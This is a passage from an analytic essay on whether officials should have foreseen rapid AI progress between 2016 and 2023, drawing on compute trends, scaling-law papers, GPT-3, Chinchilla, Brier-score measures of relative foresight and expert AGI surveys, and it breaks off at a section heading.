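The version of a source matters as well as its date. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a post about how much computing power AI developers were using, now says that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It compares this with Moore's law, the rough rule that the power of computer chips doubles every two years, which would have produced only a 7-fold increase over the same period. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves earlier wording, with a doubling time of 3.5 months, an 18-month Moore's law and a 12-fold increase. These differences are small, but OpenAI made a larger change in 2019, when it added an analysis of systems going back to 1959. Someone who reads the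 page today and dates all of it to May 2018 would credit officials with an analysis that OpenAI had not yet published.

### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter, whose study of Pearl Harbor influenced Fischhoff, distinguished signals, which are clues to what an adversary intends, from noise, which is the routine or irrelevant information around them. She argued that signals of the attack had been present in American communications, which does not mean that anyone could have recognised them. Later writers on intelligence often assume that such signals always precede a failure, an idea that the political scientist James Wirtz called the "First Law of Intelligence Failure". People who say that governments missed AGI often make the same assumption when they argue that someone should have connected the papers because they were public.

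Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, tested the assumption on declassified State Department cables from 1973 to 1979. They studied the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which many people regard as American intelligence failures, and used the quiet years of the early and mid-1970s for comparison. After removing duplicates and unreadable messages, they had about 31,000 cables on Iran and 14,000 on Afghanistan. A language model converted each cable into a list of numbers, so that cables about similar things got similar numbers. The researchers counted a cable as a possible signal if it was very unlike others from the same 90 days. To find patterns across cables that someone might have noticed, they searched for months in which the overall content changed abruptly.

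Unusual cables were slightly more common in the first half of the period than in the years just before the two events. Abrupt changes in content did become more frequent as the crises approached, but they were no larger than earlier ones. One cable that stood out strongly was about the trade in dried apricots. Some of the unusual early cables do look like excellent warnings. In 1974 and 1975, for instance, diplomats in Kabul reported that the Afghan government was unstable and that Soviet influence over the army was growing. But the government did not fall then, so analysts who had raised the alarm would have been wrong.

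The study is only suggestive. Kern and colleagues ran no significance tests, because nobody can say on which day a period of success ended and one of failure began. Their method detects whether a cable is unusual, not whether it is important, and real analysts also had secret reports. Still, the study shows that a fair check of whether a 2017 paper was a missed warning would involve counting how many other papers from that year looked just as striking and led nowhere.

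### 2016: deep learning and AlphaGo

By October 2016 officials had good evidence that AI was improving quickly at particular tasks. Most of the progress came from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers of simple computing units. In 2012 a deep learning system called AlexNet greatly improved image recognition, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In the cover letter to the 2016 report, Holdren and Smith wrote that machines had surpassed humans at some aspects of image recognition, and that they expected machines to do the same on "more and more tasks".

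AlphaGo could only play Go, so it was much weaker evidence for AGI than for the view that researchers could, with enough effort, build a superhuman system for a well-defined game. Specialists also had practical reasons to doubt that they could keep using more computing power. According to the main part of OpenAI's 2018 post *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, large experiments between 2014 and 2016 used 10 to 100 chips, and diminishing returns from adding chips limited the value of larger runs.

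Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the number of arithmetic operations used to train each of 123 notable systems, known as training compute. They concluded that large companies began training models in late 2015 with 10 to 100 times more compute than the existing trend would suggest, and that AlphaGo was the first of these models. But they sorted systems into the new trend after the fact, and said they were not confident that it was separate from the old one. In October 2016 the new trend would have included a handful of systems at most, and no reader could have distinguished it from a few exceptions to the old one.

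### 2017: errors that fell along a curve

In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, published a large study of how AI systems improve with more training data. The team, at the Chinese internet company Baidu, trained models on larger and larger portions of the same data in four fields, using about 50 years' worth of time on graphics chips. In every field the error fell along a power law,

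$$\varepsilon(m) = \alpha\, m^{\beta},$$

where $m$ is the number of training examples, $\alpha$ depends on the problem, and $\beta$ is a negative exponent that sets how quickly the error falls. Better model designs lowered the whole curve, but did not seem to make it steeper.

The exponents differed a lot between fields. The last two columns below work out what each exponent means in practice.

| Task | Exponent | Fall in error from doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
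|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 4% | about 39,000 times as much |
| Translating German into English | −0.128 | 8% | about 220 times |
| Recognising speech | −0.299 | 19% | about 10 times |
| Classifying images | −0.309 | 19% | about 9 times |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the team measured error differently in different fields, but the table shows how hard it was to tell signal from noise. The paper supported the idea that AI would keep improving as companies spent more on it, since the curves showed no sign of flattening in the range that mattered. But on these figures, language looked like the worst place to spend the money. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need "significantly more data" to improve significantly. A well-informed reader could have expected rapid progress in speech and images and slow progress in text.

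Developers later trained language models on far more data, and those models became the main route to general-purpose AI. The 2017 exponents did not show that training on that much data would be worth the cost.

### 2018: a trend in computing power

OpenAI's post of 16 May 2018 reported that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That rate is more than tenfold growth each year, and the total increase was more than 300,000-fold. OpenAI told policymakers that even a reasonable chance of rapid increases in capability made it critical to start work on safety and misuse. An official who read the post would have known about the trend from then on.

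In the post, OpenAI also gave reasons the trend might last. The biggest runs used hardware costing only a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Most neural network computing was used to run finished models, so companies could move chips from that work to training. But cost would eventually limit how many chips developers could combine, and physics would limit each chip's efficiency. OpenAI concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, which is a weaker claim than a prediction that it would continue.

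Specialists objected to OpenAI's compute trend within two months. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, examined what would follow if the compute used in experiments kept growing at that rate. According to Epoch AI's summary in *Projecting compute trends*, Carey argued that growth so far above Moore's law can't continue for many years. The evidence for the trend was also thin. It covered 15 systems, which OpenAI chose partly because they were well known and had used a lot of compute for their time, and OpenAI aimed only to estimate each system's compute to within a factor of two or three.

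Computing power was a poor guide to which research would matter. The trend ended with AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, so someone who followed the largest experiments in 2018 would have been watching systems that played games. In 2017, Google researchers had introduced the transformer, the neural network design that nearly all large language models now use. It was a public signal, in Wohlstetter's terms, but OpenAI listed it only in an appendix, with five other notable results that had used modest amounts of compute. Training it had taken roughly a nine-hundredth of the compute used to train an earlier Google translation system.

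### Failed predictions and slow cars

Officials who doubted that AGI was near had two good reasons that didn't require reading technical papers. The first was the long history of wrong predictions about AI, such as Herbert Simon's chess forecast and many of the 95 AGI predictions in the review the council had cited.

OpenAI's 2019 addition gives some reason to think that this history had become less relevant. The compute used in notable systems doubled only about every two years from 1959 to 2012, then began growing much faster. The review of 95 predictions covered 1950 to 2012, almost exactly the slow period. An official in 2019 could have cited this analysis, which did not exist in 2016, to argue that failures from those years were a poor guide to a time when developers were increasing compute tenfold each year.

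Self-driving cars were the other reason for doubt. They were the most prominent test of whether deep learning could work outside the laboratory, and companies kept missing the dates they had promised. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which did not happen. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Waymo, Google's sister company, did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the general public until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. The National Science and Technology Council had anticipated this difficulty in 2016, when it wrote that a major challenge was moving systems safely from the "closed world" of the laboratory to an "open world" where unpredictable things happen.

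A reasonable official in 2020 could have concluded from self-driving cars that an impressive demonstration may come many years before a dependable product. The comparison with language models was imperfect, because a car that fails once in ten thousand journeys may kill someone, while a chatbot can be useful even if one in ten of its answers is poor. We now know that self-driving cars were late but not impossible, since by 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities.

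### January 2020: scaling laws for language models

In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues) gave a much more exact account of how language models improve. A scaling law is a measured pattern in how a model's prediction error falls as its size, data or computing power grows. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. They measured error by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large amount of text.

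When developers spend their compute efficiently and have enough data, the loss follows

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050},$$

where $C$ is the training compute and $C_c$ is a constant. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, and for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095. The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude.

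Using ten times as much compute therefore changes the loss by a factor of

$$\frac{L(10C)}{L(C)} = 10^{-0.050} \approx 0.89,$$

a fall of about 11 percent. Halving the loss takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much compute. An official could easily have read these numbers as showing that progress was about to become unaffordable.

But an 11 percent fall in loss has a large effect over a whole passage. Suppose a model starts with a loss of 2.0, so it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 13.5 percent ($e^{-2.0}$). After the tenfold increase, its loss is about 1.78 and the typical probability is about 17 percent. These small gains multiply over a passage of 100 tokens, so the larger model assigns the true passage a probability nearly three billion times higher than the smaller one did.

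Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of their trends levelling off, but knew that they eventually had to, since nobody can predict language perfectly. Their equations also contradicted each other at large scales. Their recipe increased the training data so slowly that the law for compute eventually predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed. The two predictions crossed at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second. They thought the laws would probably break down at or before that point.

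### Why a falling loss did not predict abilities

The scaling laws did not show officials what future models would be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss led to better performance on useful language tasks, and that smooth improvement "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared this to an economy, which can grow steadily without its growth rate showing which inventions are behind it.

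One reason is that the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Very little text is arithmetic, so a model could get much better at adding numbers with hardly any effect on the average. The average could also improve a good deal because the model had learned more names and facts, while its arithmetic stayed poor.

Many tasks also require several correct steps in a row. If a problem takes ten steps and one error spoils the answer, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time solves $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 percent, of such problems. If its reliability per step rises to 98 percent, it solves about 82 percent. Someone who only counts solved problems sees an ability appear suddenly, though each step improved gradually. To predict when the ability will appear, a forecaster would need to know how reliability on that particular kind of step depends on the loss, and the scaling laws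 of 2020 did not include that.

In early 2020, an official who knew about the scaling laws could have justified a forecast that models with more compute would predict text better. Forecasting AGI by a given year would also have required assuming that predicting text well enough leads to general ability, and there was little evidence for that at the time.

### May 2020: GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) supplied some of that evidence four months later. It described OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Previous language models usually needed further training on thousands of labelled examples for each new task. GPT-3 could often attempt a task without further training, after reading an instruction and a few dozen examples in its prompt.

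Some abilities, such as arithmetic, appeared abruptly as models grew. OpenAI trained eight models of different sizes and tested each on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 of each kind. The second largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit additions and subtractions about half the time and every other kind of problem less than 10 percent of the time. The largest, GPT-3, solved 100 percent of two-digit additions, 80 percent of three-digit additions and 94 percent of three-digit subtractions. Only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions appeared in its training data, so it can't simply have memorised the answers. Kaplan and colleagues' formulas predict that GPT-3's loss would be only about 12 to 18 percent lower than the 13-billion-parameter model's, depending on whether the calculation uses compute or parameters.

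Other results would have been easier for an official to interpret. GPT-3 scored 65 percent on a set of analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, where the average applicant had scored 57 percent. About 80 Americans tried to tell short news articles written by GPT-3 from real ones and were right 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

The same paper also contained plenty of evidence for scepticism. GPT-3's accuracy was about 25 percent on four-digit sums and below 10 percent on five-digit sums. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it could not reverse the letters of a word. In longer texts it repeated and contradicted itself. It had trouble with questions such as "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?" Brown and colleagues also asked professional threat analysts whether state-backed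 hacking groups had changed their operations since the release of GPT-2, the previous model. The analysts had seen no discernible difference and thought that language models might not be worth much investment for such groups, so a security official who took that view in 2020 was following expert advice.

Brown and colleagues warned that their approach might run into the limits of learning by prediction, or "could already be running into" them, and they did not claim that scaling would get them to AGI. They suggested learning goals from human feedback, training with reinforcement learning, and adding other kinds of input such as images. These suggestions look good in hindsight, since OpenAI used human feedback and reinforcement learning to make ChatGPT, and GPT-4 could take images as input.

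*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (February 2021) is a useful record of how specialists discussed GPT-3 before anyone knew about ChatGPT. It reports that participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities had come merely from increasing the size of the model and its data. "Several" were optimistic that the trend would continue in much larger models. That wording suggests that optimism was respectable among specialists but not universal, so a reviewer shouldn't treat it as evidence of a consensus that officials ignored.

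### January 2022: the argument that compute growth would stop

In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) made the best argument for expecting a slowdown. They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University policy research group whose readers included the officials who needed such advice. They asked how long compute could keep doubling every 3.4 months and found three obstacles.

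The first was the cost of training. GPT-3 had taken about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, which they priced at $1.65 million on the cheapest assumptions, though they thought $4.6 million was a more realistic figure. The trend implied that training a model would cost more than $450 million by the end of 2021. That cost would match the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and exceed the gross domestic product of the United States in June 2026. Even if computing prices halved every two years, that last date would move back by only 11 months.

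Chips were also scarce. Lohn and Musser estimated that a model on the trend line at the end of 2025 would need every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. Even with ten times as many chips as they had counted, that point would come only a year later. The largest models also no longer fitted on one chip, so developers had to split them across chips and pass results between them. A single copy of one recent 530-billion-parameter model took up 280 chips. Some experts doubted that developers could split the work much further.

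Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, and perhaps already had. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted for its release date. They expected further AI progress to depend more on better algorithms, and advised governments to put more effort into training and attracting researchers instead of only buying computing power.

They were right that the 3.4-month doubling trend could not continue. But an official could easily have wrongly concluded that AI itself was about to slow down. Compute can grow far more slowly than tenfold a year and still grow enormously. A later projection by CNAS, a Washington think tank, showed training compute rising well beyond GPT-4's even after accounting for cost and hardware limits.

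### February 2022: how fast was compute growing?

A month after the CSET paper, Sevilla and colleagues showed that specialists disagreed even about how fast compute had grown in the past. In 2021 the researcher Alex Lyzhov had argued that growth had stalled after OpenAI published its trend, because GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero three years earlier. Sevilla and colleagues used more than three times as many systems as earlier studies and found that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010 in ordinary systems, and about every ten months in the largest. They thought previous studies had mixed these two groups and relied on too few systems.

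Any forecast depended heavily on which estimate of the doubling time it used. The table shows how much compute would grow over four years at each doubling time, and how far the loss would fall under the 2020 compute law.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in compute over four years | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | about 18,000 times | 39% |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary systems, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | about 340 times | 25% |
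| Sevilla and colleagues, largest systems, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | about 29 times | 15% |
| Lyzhov, 2018–2020 | over 2 years | less than 4 times | less than 7% |

An official in 2021 had access to OpenAI's and Lyzhov's estimates but not to the two that fell between them. An official who relied on Lyzhov's had a published argument for expecting slow progress, so it would be unfair to say they ignored the evidence. That position became harder to defend in February 2022, when the other two estimates were published, though the estimated doubling time for the largest systems was based on only 16 models and ranged from about 8 to 17 months.

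### March 2022: Chinchilla

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that leading developers had been allocating their compute inefficiently. Kaplan and colleagues had advised anyone with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and increase its training data only 1.8 times. Developers largely followed this advice, building larger models while keeping the training data at around 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times more compute, each should be about 3.2 times larger.

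DeepMind researchers tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its training data. It did better on a large range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, it scored 67.5 percent, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the earlier mistake to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how quickly a model's parameters change during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run in their 2020 study, so they underestimated how well models could do with less training data. This contributed to their conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Many of their models were also very small. Specialists had disagreed about the matter since 2017, when Hestness and colleagues found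 that data should grow faster than model size.

An official who relied on the published scaling laws between January 2020 and March 2022 was using a partly wrong recipe, which made a given amount of compute look less useful than it was. Chinchilla also weakened one reason to expect a limit. The contradiction in the 2020 equations came from letting data grow so slowly, and the new recipe removed that restriction, at least until developers ran short of text. In 2024, *Chinchilla Scaling* partly reconstructed the data and disputed one set of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, but its own estimates still supported increasing model size and data at about the same rate.

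### November 2022 to March 2023: ChatGPT and GPT-4

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a version of a model from the GPT-3 family trained with human feedback to hold a conversation. It was a smaller step for specialists than GPT-3 had been, but a much greater change for officials. They could now ask it to draft a speech or summarise a bill and judge the result themselves, without needing anyone to explain a scaling law or a benchmark.

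By early 2023 an official could hardly claim not to have heard of large language models, though in 2020 that excuse would have been believable. This makes ChatGPT's release a tempting date from which to blame governments. But trying a chatbot is a poor way to forecast AI, because it shows only what one model can do at the time. An official who was impressed by a fluent answer or put off by an invented fact had learned little about what AI would be able to do in ten years.

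GPT-4, released by OpenAI on 14 March 2023, was stronger evidence because it showed how quickly the models were changing. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10 percent. OpenAI also reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller training runs, which was good support for the scaling laws far beyond the scale of the models Kaplan and colleagues had trained. But it said that some abilities were still hard to predict, and that GPT-4 still invented facts and made reasoning errors.

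The record also became harder to reconstruct in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, hardware or training compute, citing competition and safety. OpenAI had published the size of GPT-3 and its training data. From then on, outsiders extending the compute trend had to estimate the figures for some of the most important models. For later forecasts, a reviewer has to find out which estimates were circulating at the time and whether the company had told officials more than it told the public.

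## Comparing officials with informed contemporaries

The evidence at a given date rarely points to a single probability. In late 2020, people who had read the scaling laws and GPT-3 papers could reasonably have disagreed about whether the chance of AGI by 2036 was 5 percent or 30 percent. To avoid hindsight bias, a reviewer can look up what informed people believed at the time. An official's belief was probably reasonable if it fell within their range, but an official whose belief fell far outside it needed a good reason.

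In *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser propose measuring foreign policy leaders' relative foresight, meaning how well a leader anticipated the consequences of a choice compared with other people who had similar information. They proposed this measure because they thought the usual ways of judging leaders leave too much room for reasonable disagreement.

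### Why the usual tests don't settle competence

Counting successes rewards safe bets, even when riskier ones are better. A lottery with a 60 percent chance of paying $10 pays $6 on average, while one with a 20 percent chance of paying $100 pays $20. Someone who isn't very averse to risk should choose the second, although it pays nothing four times out of five. A reviewer can add up a poker player's winnings, but governments have no such total, because there is no agreed way to weigh Jimmy Carter's failure to rescue the American hostages in Iran against his success with the Camp David Accords.

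Another approach is to ask what a perfectly rational leader would have done. Many people think Lyndon Johnson made a terrible mistake by sending combat troops to Vietnam. To prove it, a critic would need to know how likely the troops were to save South Vietnam, what the war would cost, how likely its fall was to spread communism, and how much that would have hurt the United States. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that nobody can estimate any of these precisely.

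Reviewers also look at procedure, such as whether a leader considered several options and encouraged dissent. Before Egypt attacked Israel in 1973, most of President Anwar Sadat's military advisers thought the war was a bad idea, and his war minister refused to plan it. Sadat went ahead on instinct, believing that even a small gain of territory would open the way to negotiations. His critics and admirers disagree about whether this was reckless or made him a great leader. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, we can't show that good procedure leads to better foreign policy without first agreeing which outcomes were better.

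That objection is weaker for forecasts than for decisions, because anyone can check a forecast against what happened, as Chang and colleagues did in their forecasting tournament.

### How relative foresight works

A decision depends on how likely it is to succeed and on how good success and bad failure would be. People can disagree forever about the values, but they can compare a stated probability with the outcome. Friedman and Zeckhauser do this with the Brier score in its simplest form,

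$$B = (p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability someone gave, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an official gives an event a 5 percent chance while informed contemporaries give it 15 percent.

| | Official (5%) | Contemporaries (15%) |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | $(0.05-1)^2 \approx 0.90$ | $(0.15-1)^2 \approx 0.72$ |
| The event doesn't happen | $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ | $0.15^2 = 0.0225$ |

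These scores are half what the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score would give, and both versions rank forecasters in the same order.

A Brier score means little unless you know how hard the question was. Someone who forecasts rain in the Atacama Desert will nearly always score better than someone who forecasts it on Mount Washington, where the weather is very changeable. It makes more sense to compare each forecaster with others forecasting for the same place.

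To measure relative foresight, a reviewer takes the leader's Brier score, subtracts the average score of everyone who judged the same question, and divides by the standard deviation of those scores. The division adjusts for opinions being more spread out on some questions than on others. If everyone's estimate lies between 49 and 51 percent, nobody can score much worse than average, however poor their judgement. The reviewer then averages the results over as many decisions as possible.

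### The bin Laden raid and the Afghan surge

In 2011 Barack Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Pakistan where the CIA suspected Osama bin Laden was living. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit put the chance that he was there at 95 percent. The agency's deputy director said 60 percent, and a team whose job was to be sceptical said about 40. Most other estimates were around 70 or 80. Friedman and Zeckhauser use the figures 40, 60, 70, 80 and 95, which average 69 percent. Obama concluded that the chance was fifty-fifty.

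Because bin Laden was there, Obama's Brier score was 0.25, while the average for all six estimates, including his own, was 0.15. His score was 0.74 standard deviations worse than average. The raid was one of his most celebrated successes, but his estimate counts slightly against his foresight, though not against his decision to order the raid.

If bin Laden had been somewhere else, the same fifty-fifty estimate would have scored about 0.8 standard deviations better than average. A single result depends heavily on luck. It also depends on what Obama really thought, which is uncertain because he may have sounded doubtful to protect himself in case the raid failed.

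Obama's foresight looks better in the case of the 2009 surge, when he sent 30,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan. The surge recaptured territory but failed to contain the Taliban, and most people now consider it a failure. Nobody reported probabilities, but accounts of the debate agree that Obama doubted the surge would work, while his senior generals, defence secretary and secretary of state supported it. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore count it as evidence of his foresight. They don't conclude that he was right to approve it, though a plan that will probably fail can be worth trying if enough is at stake.

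Part of the evidence that Obama doubted the surge is his memoir, published in 2020. Friedman and Zeckhauser trust it on this point because he was admitting that he had approved something he doubted. But a president whose policy has failed also has reason to remember doubting it. His months of questioning in 2009 are better evidence because they came before anyone knew how the surge would go.

### Why one event can't separate skill from luck

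In the earlier example, the official said 5 percent and the contemporaries said 15. If the contemporaries were exactly right, the event would still have an 85 percent chance of not happening, so the official would have an 85 percent chance of scoring better despite being less accurate.

Comparing forecasts on more questions helps, but slowly. The contemporaries gain 0.18 on the official each time such an event happens and lose 0.02 each time it doesn't, so they come out ahead only if more than 10 percent of the events happen. Their chance of finishing ahead is about 60 percent with 20 independent questions of this kind and about 90 percent with 100.

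Governments haven't made anything like 100 independent forecasts about AGI. Even if an official had given AGI by 2036 a 5 percent chance every year since 2016, all those forecasts would prove good or bad together, so they would count as little more than one.

Nobody can calculate a Brier score for a forecast about AGI by 2036 until the outcome is known, but a reviewer can already compare an official's forecast with those of contemporaries. This requires turning words into numbers. Friedman and Zeckhauser cite a 2015 study in which the psychologist David Mandel asked people what probability they took various phrases in intelligence reports to mean. The median answer for "very unlikely" was 10 percent, which is a reasonable central figure for what Holdren and Smith meant by it.

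### Should officials have been surprised?

Relative foresight concerns only how accurate a belief was. If ministers had a poor forecast of AI, a reviewer also wants to know whether their analysts got it wrong or the ministers ignored good advice. *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy* (Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer, 2020) offers a way to find out. The framework is based on more than 170 interviews and six cases, including the Rwandan genocide, the Arab uprisings and Russia's annexation of Crimea.

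Ikani and colleagues ask how surprised people were before considering blame. A surprise is "perfect" if nobody had considered the event, "significant" if people had considered it but thought it impossible or very unlikely, and "partial" if they had thought it possible but unlikely. They also ask which features were surprising, such as the event's timing or form, and who in government was surprised. They advise reviewers to look for signs of surprise from the time, such as a sudden shift of staff and attention. Memory is a poor guide because analysts may play down their surprise to avoid looking incompetent, while decision-makers may exaggerate theirs to excuse having done nothing.

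If AGI arrived in 2032, Holdren and Smith would be significantly surprised, but not completely, because their government had discussed AGI in print and knew that some experts expected it by 2030.

Ikani and colleagues then set six criteria, three mainly for the analysts who supply knowledge and three for the people who use it. The last column of the table below applies them to AI.

| Applies to | Criterion | Applied to AI |
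|---|---|---|
| Analysts | Accuracy | The probability they gave for AGI by 2036 should have fitted the evidence at the time. |
| Analysts | Timeliness | A briefing on GPT-3 in mid-2020 would have given ministers more than two years to hire specialists before ChatGPT, while one in December 2022 would have come too late. |
| Analysts | Convincingness | A minister would learn more from an example of a task that the previous model couldn't do than from an exponent of 0.050. |
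| Decision-makers | Attention and priority | Ministers could reasonably put off one speculative paper during the pandemic, but not a warning that several of their own agencies endorsed. |
| Decision-makers | Openness to unwelcome claims | Ministers who expected language models to stall should have heard from people who expected rapid progress, and enthusiasts should have heard from sceptics. |
| Decision-makers | Acceptance of the analysis | A minister could accept a 15 percent chance of AGI and still decide not to act, but shouldn't dismiss the figure because AGI sounds like science fiction. |

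Ikani and colleagues warn that analysts can be right for the wrong reasons, for example when two mistakes cancel out. An official in 2020 would have been right by luck if they had predicted excellent chatbots because a company had exaggerated what its model could do.

Three factors should make a reviewer more lenient or more demanding. One is how hard the case was to diagnose. People find sharp breaks from the past difficult to foresee, and they discount sources that have raised false alarms before. Western governments hesitated to believe Georgia's warnings about Russia in 2008 because Georgia had a reputation for false alarms. AI researchers had a similar reputation because of their long history of failed predictions.

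The comparison also depends on the expertise available to officials. After the Ukraine crisis, many European countries regretted how few Russian speakers they had. A shortage of machine learning specialists could similarly excuse individual officials, but in 2016 the White House could consult the computer scientist Ed Felten.

The political environment can also distract people. The council published its report three months before a new president took office, so it had little time to follow up on its recommendations. Ikani and colleagues still expect governments to reserve some attention for distant threats even when they are busy.

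All six of the framework's cases were crises that actually happened, a weakness Jervis found in most studies of intelligence failure. The framework also doesn't weight its criteria, so two reviewers could agree on every criterion and still reach different verdicts. It works best for finding where a mistake occurred, after a comparison with contemporaries has shown that there probably was one.

### Expert forecasts from 2016 to 2022

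Researchers have been collecting expert forecasts of advanced AI for long enough to provide yardsticks for several dates.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey conducted in May and June 2016 of people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 replied. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from late 2019, with a definition that also allowed for "almost every" task. The research group AI Impacts used the 2016 wording again in a survey that received 738 replies between June and August 2022 (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022).

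Another source for 2020 is the detailed individual forecast in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, posted that September. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would greatly speed up economic growth, and when developers would be able to afford that much. She based the first estimate mostly on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled that the calculation had been close to her overall view, but that her numbers had varied with the day and with how she framed the question.

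| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 10% by 2025, 50% by 2061 |
| Late 2019 | Researchers | Machines do every or almost every human task | 50% by 2060 |
| September 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI | About 15% by 2036, 50% by about 2050 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 researchers | Same as 2016 | 50% by 2059 |

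Officials couldn't have read all of these surveys at the time. Grace and colleagues published their results seven months after the White House report, and the 2019 survey didn't appear until 2022. The surveys are still useful for comparison because they record what people with much the same public evidence believed.

The surveys also don't measure exactly what the council was forecasting. A machine that matched a person at every cognitive task would count as AGI by the council's definition, but it could still fall short of the surveys' definition if it was too expensive or couldn't install wiring. The surveyed researchers would presumably have expected AGI as the council defined it somewhat earlier than the dates in the table.

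Expert forecasts also go out of date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a repeat of the survey in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The date for a 50 percent chance had moved to 2047, from 2060 in the 2022 survey (a recalculation had added a year to the original figure). A British minister who spoke in March 2023 should be compared with the 2022 respondents, because the October answers reflect seven more months of evidence that nobody had in March.

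### Survey answers shift with wording

Small changes in a question can move an expert forecast by decades. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives fuller results from the survey by Grace and colleagues. Respondents who named the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50 percent chance of arriving gave a median of 40 years away. Others, who gave the chance that it would arrive within 40 years, put it at a median of only 30 percent. A third group considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, before considering all occupations. When these respondents named a year for a 50 percent chance, the median was 90 years away.

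This makes it hard to say what researchers in 2016 thought about the next 20 years. Here are four answers from the same survey. The second and third assume that the probability rises in a straight line between the years for 10 and 50 percent.

| Basis | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|
| Respondents who gave a probability for 20 years | 10% |
| Respondents who gave years for set probabilities | about 18% |
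| Combined forecast of both groups | about 22% |
| Respondents who considered occupations first and gave a probability for 20 years | 0.01% |

The last answer is implausible because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every job, so full automation can't come later than high-level machine intelligence. The respondents may have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, although they were instructed not to.

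Holdren and Smith were at the bottom of the range of the other three answers if "very unlikely" meant 10 percent, and well below that range if it meant 2 percent. Either way, a gap of a few percentage points between an official and a survey is too small to support a complaint, because rewording the survey could close it, but a gap of 30 points could support one.

Wording matters less when the surveys are used to track change, provided that the questions stay the same. Grace, Stewart and colleagues found that in the 2023 survey, respondents asked to name years still gave much earlier dates than those asked for probabilities (17 years away compared with 34). But even 34 years was shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, so wording can't explain the whole shift.

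### Experts can be wrong together

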